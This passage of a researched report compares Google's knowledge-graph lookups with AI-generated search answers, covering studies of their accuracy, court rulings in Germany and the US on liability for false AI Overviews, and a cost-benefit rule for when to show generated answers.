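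Evaluators judged the stored figures accurate far more often than the models' own figures. For the smaller of two models, they judged 57.7% of 366 stored figures accurate, compared with 4.9% of the model's. For the larger model, the shares were 58.8% and 16.7% of 114 figures. In most of the failures, the lookup returned a related statistic, often because Data Commons lacked the right one. In some, the model's query was irrelevant. The stored figures that failed were therefore not necessarily false as records.

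Many lookups also found nothing. Data Commons returned a figure for 46% of the smaller model's requests and 28% of the larger model's, according to the counts in the paper's tables, although the share given in the text is 23–24%.

The other version fetched whole tables before answering and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. The input averaged 38,000 tokens. About 99% of the numbers in the answers matched the tables, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions the model drew from them were accurate. Some were false, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others had no basis in the data, such as the claim that a median age of 35 means a place has many young professionals. Coverage was low here too, with only 24 to 29 of the 101 test questions getting an answer with figures from Data Commons.

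Google has since opened Data Commons to other AI systems. In September 2025 it released a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to outside data (Shah, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, 2025). By February 2026, developers could use a version on Google Cloud instead of running their own (Moscoe, *Access public data insights faster*, 2026). The server makes lookups easier, but the model still has to retrieve the right figure and interpret it correctly.

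In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), most of them at Meta, tested whether a graph adds anything to ordinary web retrieval, which DataGemma had not tested. They wrote 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, films and general subjects, and saved up to 50 web pages for each. They also built simulated graphs with 2.6 million entities, some with deliberately similar names. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on 1,335 of the questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

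| Material given to GPT-4 Turbo | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right minus wrong | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Extracts from 5 web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 | 44% |
| The same, plus graph data | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 16.2 | 38% |
| Extracts from up to 50 pages, plus graph data | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 | 41% |

Adding graph data to the five pages gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yang and colleagues think this is because graph facts are brief and precise. But GPT-4 Turbo's net score was highest when it had no material, because it left more than half the questions unanswered. With search results, it attempted many more questions, and most of the extra answers were wrong.

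The test has no condition with graph data alone, so it can't show whether a graph is a better source than the web. It also favours the graph somewhat, because the researchers created 45% of the questions from graph data. They estimated that the saved web pages contained the answer to 74% of these questions and 93% of the others.

Later systems have scored higher. *CacheRAG* (2026) describes a system that learns from earlier questions how to search the CRAG graphs. It was 13.2% more accurate than the best previous system in the comparison, and 98.9% of its queries ran. It also hallucinated slightly more, which the paper attributes to the final step, in which the model summarises its findings. Meta's follow-up test, *CRAG-MM* (2025), uses questions about images. The best simple system answered only 50% correctly, with a net score of 32, and adding web search again increased hallucinations slightly.

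### Checking proposed answers against the graph

Salnikov and colleagues reverse the order: the model answers first, and a program checks the graph afterwards. For the *Titanic* question, the model might propose Kate Winslet, DiCaprio and many others. For each candidate, a program finds the shortest paths through Wikidata to the entities in the question. DiCaprio is linked directly to the film, as a cast member, and to Los Angeles, his birthplace. Winslet is linked directly to the film but only indirectly to the city. A ranking program scores the candidates, partly on these paths, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

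Reranking can work because the right answer is often among a model's top 10 to 40 candidates even when its first choice is wrong. The researchers tested the method on Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions, leaving out those answered by a number, "yes" or "no", since these answers have no entity in the graph to connect to. The best ranker, which read the paths as text, clearly improved the answers of two older models but helped the stronger Mixtral much less. Some simple rankers made Mixtral's results slightly worse by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Today's leading models are much stronger than Mixtral, so they may gain little from reranking on well-known subjects.

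On Mintaka, the program also received the correct identifiers for the entities in each question, which a search engine would have to find. And a path doesn't show that a candidate is the correct answer. When Salnikov and colleagues explored Wikidata with their own tool, the shortest path between the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin and China went through Japan.

*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had the model build a small graph for each question instead of using an existing one. One question asked which play was the original basis for Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*, which the pianist Dag Achatz had transcribed. The model first turned the question into triples about Achatz, Bernstein and the dances. It used knowledge from its training to add a triple linking the dances to *West Side Story*, then searched the web and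 added another linking that musical to *Romeo and Juliet*, the answer.

On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi used to test AI Overviews, this method raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 16.6% with ordinary text retrieval to 37.1%. However, the text retrieval used only Wikipedia, while this method also used Google Search, so the better search may explain much of the gain. Adding the search step raised GPT-4o's score from 24.9% to 43.3% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 25.3% to 23.5%.

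A graph built this way also lacks the main protection of a lookup, because the model can write a false triple from memory, fail to correct it, and then answer faithfully from it.

### Errors that survive the lookup

A query can run without error and return a true fact that answers a different question. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) gives an example from a test set's answer key, in which the query for when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon looked up the launch date. Apollo 11 launched on 16 July 1969 and landed four days later, so a model that answered the question from this result would give the wrong date.

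Queries seem to fail more often from errors of meaning than from errors of syntax. In a test on a graph of scientific research, *GGC* (2026) classed 42 of 56 failed queries as errors of meaning and the other 14 as errors of syntax. Correcting suspect queries before running them raised the share of correct queries from 80.7% to 91.6%.

Models often choose the wrong identifiers. *InteracSPARQL* (2025) counted 71 wrong entities and 55 wrong relations in queries by GPT-4o. When models were given an accurate description of the query in plain language, the results were nearly perfect, so the query language was not the main difficulty. *SAGA* (2026) sorted 111 wrong answers from an earlier system into 41 with a relation that didn't suit the type of entity, 37 with the wrong entity and 33 with a badly structured query. A type check can catch the mismatched relations, such as one meant for species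 in a query about a person, but not the mix-up of the two Apollo dates.

A query can also be too narrow. According to *MARS* (2026), a request for all Argentine films returned one film when the answer key had 4,088. That error is easy to notice, but the system also limits every list to 1,000 results, and a fluent summary of the first 1,000 films might not mention that the rest were missing.

If the graph has no matching triple, the system should say so. In one example from *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the question was who published the novel *Writers & Lovers*. The system found the right book, but Wikidata listed no publisher for it, so the result was empty. Wikidata also recorded a Grammy for the singer John Prine without linking it to his album *Fair & Square*, so a query about whether the album had won found nothing. The paper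 also examined five cases in which the model wrote no query. In one of them, the model answered from memory, and a reader could easily mistake such an answer for one from the graph.

The model may also confidently repeat a false triple from the graph. In *SPARQL-LLM*, the Commonwealth of Nations was given as the most populous country because the data classed this association of states as a country. Most language models could probably have caught the mistake from memory. But instructing a model to rely only on the graph, as Fact Finder does, discourages it from correcting the graph's errors as well as from adding its own.

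Even when a model is given the right triples, it can write claims that they don't support. Salnikov and colleagues used two small models to turn graph paths into text. From triples recording that DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles and was in the cast of *Titanic*, one model wrote that he had played Jack Sparrow, a character from a different film series. The other described him as a member of the ship's crew. The second model also described the novelist Louisa May Alcott and the fictional girl Ramona Quimby as "both men", although the graph recorded both as female. Current models would rarely make such crude mistakes, but DataGemma's unfounded claim about young professionals is a subtler example of the same problem.

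Some of the errors counted in these tests are mistakes in the answer keys. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) examined 50 answers marked wrong on ComplexWebQuestions, a common test set, and found that about half were not the system's fault. In one case, the key listed *Pacific Rim* as the actor Charlie Hunnam's most recent film, but the system had named *Crimson Peak*, which came out later. On the same test set, Wu and colleagues' method scored 68.7% and the best rival 67.4%, a difference too small to mean much when the key is this unreliable.

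### AI-written text in knowledge panels

Google has also added generated text to knowledge panels, the boxes that display information from its graph. The newsletter Wikify reported on an AI-written summary in Patricia Arquette's panel. The report is undated, but the other news it covers suggests early 2025. At that time, Wikify found such summaries only for people in entertainment and the arts, including Brad Pitt and Steven Spielberg. Arquette's was longer than the usual two sentences from Wikipedia and also described her as an advocate for social and political issues.

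Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knowledge Panel AI Overview With Reference Links* (2025) confirms the change and shows that it had spread beyond celebrities. In April 2025, the panel for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had an AI-written section headed "Overview". The note "References: Wikipedia, +3" appeared below it, and readers could expand the section to see the sources.

In 2022, people noticed that Google was writing its own descriptions of cities such as London in knowledge panels instead of quoting Wikipedia. Danny Sullivan of Google replied that this was not new, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Can Write Its Own Knowledge Panels* (2022). The site could only guess that AI had written the descriptions. Its later report, *Google AI Writing Some Search Knowledge Panels* (2024), quotes Johannes Beus of Sistrix, a company that analyses search results,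 who had found AI summaries in several panels that April. The summaries drew on Wikipedia and three other sources, and a disclaimer described them as experimental.

A knowledge panel may combine a date from the graph, a passage copied from Wikipedia and a paragraph written by a language model. Google's help page calls panels "automatically generated", but that phrase fits all three, so readers can't tell from it which kinds of error to expect.

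A single link to Wikipedia suggests that a panel's description is quoted, while a list of several sources suggests that it is generated. But readers can't tell from the kind of person they look up which type of description they will get. In August 2026, when Sam Altman's panel wrongly reported his death, its description still came from Wikipedia, according to McNeal. Pichai's panel had an AI-written description more than a year earlier. Labels aren't a dependable guide either. In September 2025, Google seemed to be testing a format that combined an AI Overview with features of a knowledge panel but left out the "AI Overview" label, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overview With Knowledge Panel* (2025), although the site could not reproduce it.

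## How errors are corrected and who is liable for them

Google corrects a stored fact by changing one triple, and every later lookup then returns the new value. A generated answer has no such record to change, because the model writes the text again for each search. This makes a false statement harder to remove permanently, and has led several courts to ask who made the statement.

### Correcting a knowledge panel

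Suppose Google's graph wrongly gives the novelist Ilse Varga's birthplace as Vienna, and someone at Google finds the triple and replaces "Vienna" with "Graz". That edit corrects her panel, direct answers about her birthplace and any list of people born in Graz. But if the error came from her publisher's website and is still there, the next automatic update may bring it back. The correction will last only if the website is also changed or the system is made to ignore it for this fact.

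Outsiders can't edit the triple, but anyone can report an error through the "Feedback" link on a panel. Google says it analyses these reports to learn how mistakes got past its automatic checks and to improve the graph in general. It also removes facts that break its policies. Google gives priority to civic, medical, scientific and historical topics and to cases with a risk of serious and immediate harm, so an error in a minor novelist's birthplace would be a low priority.

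People and organisations can also claim the panels about themselves. Once Google has verified them, they can suggest changes directly, but Google still decides whether to make them. Google says it may remove a fact if legal documents, expert consensus or reputable primary sources show it to be false or outdated. It may also remove unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing. It may decline to act when a fact is reasonably disputed or the evidence is weak. Varga could presumably settle the matter with a birth certificate, but a company disputing its founding date might not have such clear evidence.

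Claiming a panel doesn't help people who appear in someone else's panel, as Hristo Georgiev did when his photo was shown in the serial killer's. They have to use the feedback link or a legal removal form, which asks for the panel's exact address and the legal reason for removal. A panel that is accurate but appears for the wrong person's name is also hard to fix. Google says its systems automatically determine which searches bring up a panel, and that this "isn't something we can or would influence".

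Google's help pages give no deadline for any of these requests. The cases of Sam Altman and Amy Wilentz suggest that a panel can take hours to months to reflect a corrected source, but they don't show how quickly Google acts on feedback.

### Correcting a generated answer

Google has several ways to stop an AI Overview from giving Vienna as Varga's birthplace, but each can miss the error or cause new ones. If Google blocks overviews for "Where was Ilse Varga born?", the error may still appear in a search for "Ilse Varga early life". Ranking the publisher's page lower may not help if bookshops have copied the same biography. A rule against sentences that connect Varga with Vienna might also remove a true one about a reading she gave there. Changing the model affects answers to many other questions and may make some of them worse. AI Overviews still advised people to put glue on pizza after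 Google's first round of changes.

Corrections to generated answers are also harder to verify than corrections to a knowledge graph, where a single lookup shows whether a triple has changed. If a false sentence appears in one generated answer out of ten, and the answers vary independently, ten searches will all miss it about 35% of the time. It takes 29 searches without the error to be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than one answer in ten, and those searches test only one wording of the question.

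German court records show how two complaints went. The first concerned a Munich publishing company and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, a search for the name of the company's online shop and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The overview linked the publishers to other companies with which they had no connection, according to LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts. A search six days later produced similar accusations.

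The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still brought up a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed to warn readers not to confuse the business with the dubious one. Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the old text.

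The second complaint concerned AI Mode and also involved entity conflation. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June. On 28 August, a colleague told him what a search for his name and "Freistellung" (release from duties) had returned. AI Mode attributed to him a release from duties, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter of 15 September did not resolve the problem either, and searches with other terms brought up similar texts. A court banned the statements on 24 September, 27 days after he had learned of them.

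These two cases can't show how long a typical correction takes, because they reached court only after Google had not resolved the complaints to the claimants' satisfaction. Simpler complaints may well be resolved more quickly.

### The Munich ruling

German law treats a search engine that lists a false statement differently from one that makes it. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled in 2018 that a search engine doesn't have to check the pages it lists and must act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote those pages and cannot investigate their claims, and that people could hardly use the internet without search engines. In 2013, the court had ruled that autocomplete suggestions are the search engine's own content, but that the engine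 normally had to act on them only after receiving a notice.

Google argued that the rule for listed pages also covers AI Overviews, because they only display other people's information automatically. It said the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious violation. Google also cited reviews in which customers complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service.

LG München I rejected this on 28 May and held Google directly responsible. The overviews gave a newly worded answer to the question, grouped the accusations under new headings and included advice on what readers should do. Above all, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publishers with the companies in question. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers.

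The court also found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone, and people can use the internet without overviews. The publishers would also have had little other protection. They could not sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some checking to disprove might stay online. For similar reasons, the court denied Google the exemption that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content.

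Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. In practice, few readers open any of the links. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because further research could disprove it. It compared overviews to newspaper front pages, where a publisher can be liable for a self-contained headline even if the article inside is accurate. It added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

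The court did not have to decide whether Google is responsible before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. It suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a notice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, which is the clearest difference from the rule for listed pages.

The injunction bans eight claims about the publishing company and seven about its subsidiary, including that they run scams and often change names to avoid identification. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected two other requests, one because the publishers had not shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false, and the other because the claim did not appear in either overview.

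Google was still subject to the injunction even though its new overview was accurate. It had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the old claims returned, and the court found that its algorithms might generate them again. If the claims had come from a stored fact, Google could at least have shown that the record had changed.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability unusual. The injunction is preliminary, and Tech Times reported in June that Google would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). There seems to be no decision on an appeal yet.

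### Other German decisions

The doctor's case went to the regional court in Aachen, which followed the Munich reasoning and banned three versions of the AI Mode text. It held Google responsible because the company provides the AI search and had refused to act despite two detailed complaints. The court also thought Google could easily have checked the claims by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the claims were false. This test is generally unreliable, because a model may accept a false objection as readily as a true one. The court had better evidence in this case, including a sworn statement from the doctor and its own knowledge that the criminal case had been against someone else. Pfitzer, writing three weeks after the order, mentions no appeal.

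A Berlin court took a different view of Google's role four days after the Munich judgment. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's request to stop AI Overviews and AI Mode from naming its brands when users asked for "Duftzwillinge", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known scents. It found that Google does not steer the content of the answers and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The Munich court had attributed the text to Google because nobody else can influence the algorithms.

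The two rulings conflict less than this contrast suggests, because the courts decided different legal questions. To win its trade mark claim, the perfume company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication and controlled that use. A company can make a false statement about someone without using their trade mark in this sense. The perfume company also did not base its case on Google failing to act after a complaint. Even so, the Berlin court's description of Google as a technical intermediary is useful to Google in other cases, and regional courts in Germany do not bind one another.

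Businesses may also have a claim under competition law. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt Regional Court has found that false AI answers can, under certain conditions, count as an unlawful obstruction of competitors.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The best-known American case over an AI Overview is Wolf River Electric v. Google. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River filed a defamation suit in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025. The case's current status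 is unclear.

In a federal defamation case in Illinois, the plaintiff says a Google AI Overview described him as a convicted drug criminal serving a life sentence for several murders. Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025) reported that Google's motion to dismiss was still pending in November 2025. It is unclear whether the judge has since ruled on it.

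PPC Land counted at least six American defamation suits over AI text in two years, not all of them about search. Google asked a court to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, which appears to be about its chatbot. According to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Google's position is that it should not be held responsible for its AI's alleged hallucinations.

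American law also distinguishes between a company's own statements and other people's. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for information that someone else provided. This protection should not apply if a court decides that Google itself provided the text of an overview. The plaintiff will usually still have to prove fault to win damages. A private person may need to show only carelessness, but a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That could be difficult when no employee read the text before it appeared, so a complaint that Google ignored would probably be important evidence. The German injunctions did not require fault, and the publishers and the doctor were not asking for damages.

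### Repeated claims and new ones

Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). This is a good argument when the overview repeats its sources accurately. The Munich injunction also covers claims that the publishers ignored written enquiries and failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Google said that customer reviews contained similar complaints, but the court replied that Google had adopted the claims by rewording them, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them true.

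If Google had just listed the reviews, it would have had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. An accurate summary therefore carries a greater legal risk than a list of links to the same complaints, and a cautious company might withhold useful summaries of critical reviews. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that it had offered no evidence for this.

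The argument against Google is strongest when no source contains the false claim. The Munich publishers could not ask the law firm to correct an article that never mentioned them, and the doctor could not correct reports that were presumably accurate about the other professor. Only Google could remove those errors. But if an overview repeats a false birthplace for Varga from her publisher's website, she can ask the publisher to correct the page, and the correction will also help readers who never saw the overview.

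The same distinction could matter for knowledge panels, although none of these cases concerned one. Copying a false date from Wikipedia into a panel is fairly close to listing someone else's claim. But if a panel shows one man's photo beside a description of another man's crimes, it makes a new claim that neither source contains, and by the Munich court's reasoning it would be hard to call that a mere search result.

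## When a search engine should show a generated answer

Google could leave the AI Overview out of any results page and show only links. Whether readers are better off with the generated answer depends on how likely it is to be right, how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one harms.

### A simple rule

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. A right answer is worth b to the reader and a wrong one costs h, both compared with showing only links. Showing the answer brings an average gain of pb − (1 − p)h, which is above zero when

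p > h ÷ (b + h)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (h = 9b), an answer needs a more than 90% chance of being right to be worth showing. AI Overviews were right 91% of the time in Oumi's second test, just above that threshold. Over 100 answers, readers gain 91b and lose 9 × 9b = 81b, for a net gain of 10b. If h = 19b, the threshold rises to 95%, and the same 100 answers produce a net loss of 80b.

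Readers who see only links can also end up with a wrong answer. The Decoder notes that Oumi's study did not address whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. Suppose readers who rely on links get the right answer to some type of question 97% of the time. If the time an overview saves is worth 2% as much as getting a right answer instead of a wrong one, the search engine should show the overview only if it is right at least 97 − 2 = 95% of the time. For a trivial question, such as who played a minor part in an old film, the time saved might be worth 20% as much, which lowers the threshold to 77%. For a question about a drug dose, the time saved is worth almost nothing by comparison, so the overview should be about as accurate as readers would be without it.

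There seems to be no good measurement of how accurate readers are with links alone. Xu and colleagues offer a partial guide by scoring the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, and all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But the first link alone averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for sites cited in overviews on the same searches. A reader who opens only the top result therefore tends to start from a slightly more credible site than those the overview cites, while one who scrolls down will see many more social media posts.

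If the knowledge graph also has an answer and an error in either would do equal harm, the search engine should show whichever is more likely to be right on that question, provided it is reliable enough to show at all. For a birthplace with a good source, that will usually be the graph answer. If someone new took office this morning, an answer generated from today's news may be the better choice.

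Comparing the two answers can also expose errors. Suppose the graph is right 97% of the time and the generated answer 95%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on only 0.15% of questions, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. When they disagree, the graph is right a little over 60% of the time, so the engine would usually do better to show links.

### What the rule leaves out

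The two systems share some sources, so in practice their errors are related. If they give the same wrong answer to 2% of questions, about one in 48 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If their errors were unrelated, at most about one in 600 would be wrong.

Applying the rule also requires the chance that a particular answer is right, and published tests give only averages. Suppose an engine is right 99% of the time on half of its questions and 83% on the other half, or 91% overall. With h = 19b, showing every answer loses 80b per 100 questions, but showing only the answers to the easier half gains 40b. A system whose average accuracy is too low may still have many answers worth showing, if it can identify them.

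A wrong answer does less harm if readers can easily check it. If half the people who saw a wrong answer noticed the mistake and lost nothing by it, the harm would fall from 19b to 9.5b, and the bar for showing an answer would fall from 95% to about 90.5%. Readers rarely open the sources, so the real reduction is probably much smaller.

Finally, the rule treats each answer as either right or wrong, but an overview with 13 claims can answer the reader's question correctly and still contain an error elsewhere.

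### When AI Overviews appear

Google's stated policy, like the rule, is that an overview should add something to the ordinary results and that Google should have high confidence in it. The company makes exceptions for sensitive topics, breaking news and searches with few good pages. Google says it requires more reliable supporting sources for questions about health or money, and many of these overviews advise readers to consult an expert. Google does not publish the level of confidence it requires, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm it assumes a wrong answer does.

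A Google Ads help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Help Doc On Ads In AI Overviews & Experiences*, says that the queries that trigger overviews generally have "no one right answer". The trigger rates Xu and colleagues measured only partly fit this description. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of trending queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 84.3% for questions starting with "how" and 73.4% for "why", but only 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Still, nearly half of the "who" questions triggered an overview, though most of them presumably have one right answer. The rate for "when" questions was 72.6%.

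Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found even higher rates for simple facts in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. In December 2025, they collected results for 11,500 queries, including 1,000 from Natural Questions, a standard research set. One was "when was the first cell phone call made", which a single stored date would answer. Google showed an overview for 86.2% of these questions, and for 76.5% when the researchers reduced them to keywords, such as "first cell phone call". Phrasing a search as a question may therefore matter less than the trending searches suggest, where the rates were 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for keywords. Many of the trending keyword searches were probably names of people or sports teams, with no particular question behind them.

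Searches on the same topic can also differ widely in how often they produce an overview. Overviews appeared for only 7.5% of the trending political searches that Xu and colleagues collected, but Grossman and colleagues got one for 93.8% of their searches asking what individual members of Congress and losing candidates were known for. The rate for trending health searches was 26.6%, almost twice the average for all topics. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found a rate of 84% for questions about baby care and pregnancy. Google had suppressed some other overviews in that study, many of which contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

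Google seems cautious about new topics. In a separate test by Grossman and colleagues, overviews appeared for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. This caution makes sense. An overview for one of the newly trending queries named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

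### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The New York Times reported that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*. The calculation uses more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot gave a figure of more than 57 million, which matches a 10% error rate under the same assumption that every search shows an overview.

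But many searches show no overview, as Ortiz points out. If overviews appear at the 13.7% rate for trending searches, the total falls to about 7 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed a rate of 50% and estimated 616 million a day, or about 26 million an hour.

The share of all searches that show an overview is unknown, but 13.7% is probably too low. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries, compared with 51.5% of 5,000 queries from real users that they consider representative. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found them for about 18% of searches in Pew's browsing data from March 2025. Overviews have become more common since then. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews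 & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates from two companies that track search results, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found overviews for 97.0% of its 499 English queries, so the rate depends heavily on which queries are chosen.

The error rate is just as uncertain, because the 9% comes from SimpleQA, whose questions are short and often obscure. The last column of the table shows the totals if 3% of overviews on real searches were wrong, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

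| Basis for the trigger rate | Trigger rate | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong | Wrong answers an hour, if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search shows an overview | 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| Real users' queries, December 2025 | 51.5% | 26 million | 9 million |
| Semrush, July 2026 | 48% | 25 million | 8 million |
| Similarweb, July 2026 | 43% | 22 million | 7 million |
| US adults' searches, March 2025 | 18% | 9 million | 3 million |
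| Trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

At a 9% error rate, Google would show 20 million wrong overviews an hour if about 39% of searches showed an overview. The newspaper's claim is plausible for mid-2026, but it depends on two numbers that nobody outside Google can confirm. Even an exact total would be a poor measure of harm, because it would count a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose equally.

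### The Guardian's health investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had given misleading medical advice. One told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid fatty foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the usual advice and that following the overview could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity.

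Google then withdrew its overviews for two searches that asked about normal ranges, one worded "liver blood tests" and the other "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search still produced an overview. The change applied only to specific phrases, not to health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions could still bring up an overview. Google said it does not comment on individual removals but takes action when overviews lack context or fall short of its policies.

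Blocking phrases one by one is unlikely to work well, because small changes in wording can change the whole answer. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the overviews' source lists was 0.69 when the researchers ran the same query twice and 0.49 when they edited it. The text also tended to change more when the sources changed more.

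A knowledge graph could produce the same error about liver tests if it stored one normal range for everyone, because a lookup would return that range without context. A safe answer would need separate ranges for different patients, or a warning that the numbers depend on the person.

The Guardian's examples don't show how often health overviews are wrong, since journalists tend to report the worst cases they find. The later health audit by Agnoli and colleagues is better evidence of frequency. The harm from these errors is much harder to measure. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. The OECD logged the Guardian's findings as an AI incident in *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), but it relied on press coverage,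 so errors that no journalist finds would be missing. Without better records, anyone who applies the rule to health questions has to guess the value of h.

### Wide use or narrow use

The best argument for showing generated answers widely is that they can answer questions a knowledge graph can't. A graph has no triple that explains how to clean a pizza stone or compares two treatments. Google says overviews are most useful for complex questions that once took several searches. Despite the warnings about harm, Menczer also says AI health answers explain things in plain language and improve access for people who face language or literacy barriers.

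Rising accuracy strengthens this argument. With h = 9b, the 85% accuracy that Oumi measured in October 2025 would have left readers 50b worse off per 100 answers, whereas 91% leaves them 10b better off. Google's models have improved since, although its best ones don't reach everyone. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, reports that Google extended Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode to Pro subscribers in November 2026. Carbon rarely guesses when tested from memory, but that result does not measure how often the overviews that most people see are wrong.

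Google also says that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. The randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives little support for the claim about satisfaction, because people rated the quality of information about equally with and without overviews.

Critics object mainly to showing generated answers at the top of the page by default. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz that placing error-prone answers above the links is a "huge liability", and he worries most about health searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, argues that this placement implies people should trust the answer, and that a small disclaimer cannot undo that impression. A company that shows more answers also takes on more legal risk, at least under the Munich court's reasoning.

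Children may be less able to judge an answer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated Google's AI answers an "unacceptable risk", according to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*. The problems included inaccurate information and poor handling of mental health crises. Google replied that the searches were "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", as quoted by McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*. If that is true, the report cannot show how often children see bad answers. Google's defence is weaker for crisis searches, where even rare failures can do great harm. Common Sense Media also criticised the AI for completing homework, so the report is only partly about factual errors.

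Generated answers can also harm people other than the reader. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, and those pages lose income when fewer people visit. The researchers worry that publishers will then produce less of the reliable material that overviews depend on. This harm would build up slowly, with no single answer causing much of it, so judging answers one at a time will not reveal it.

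### Options for showing answers

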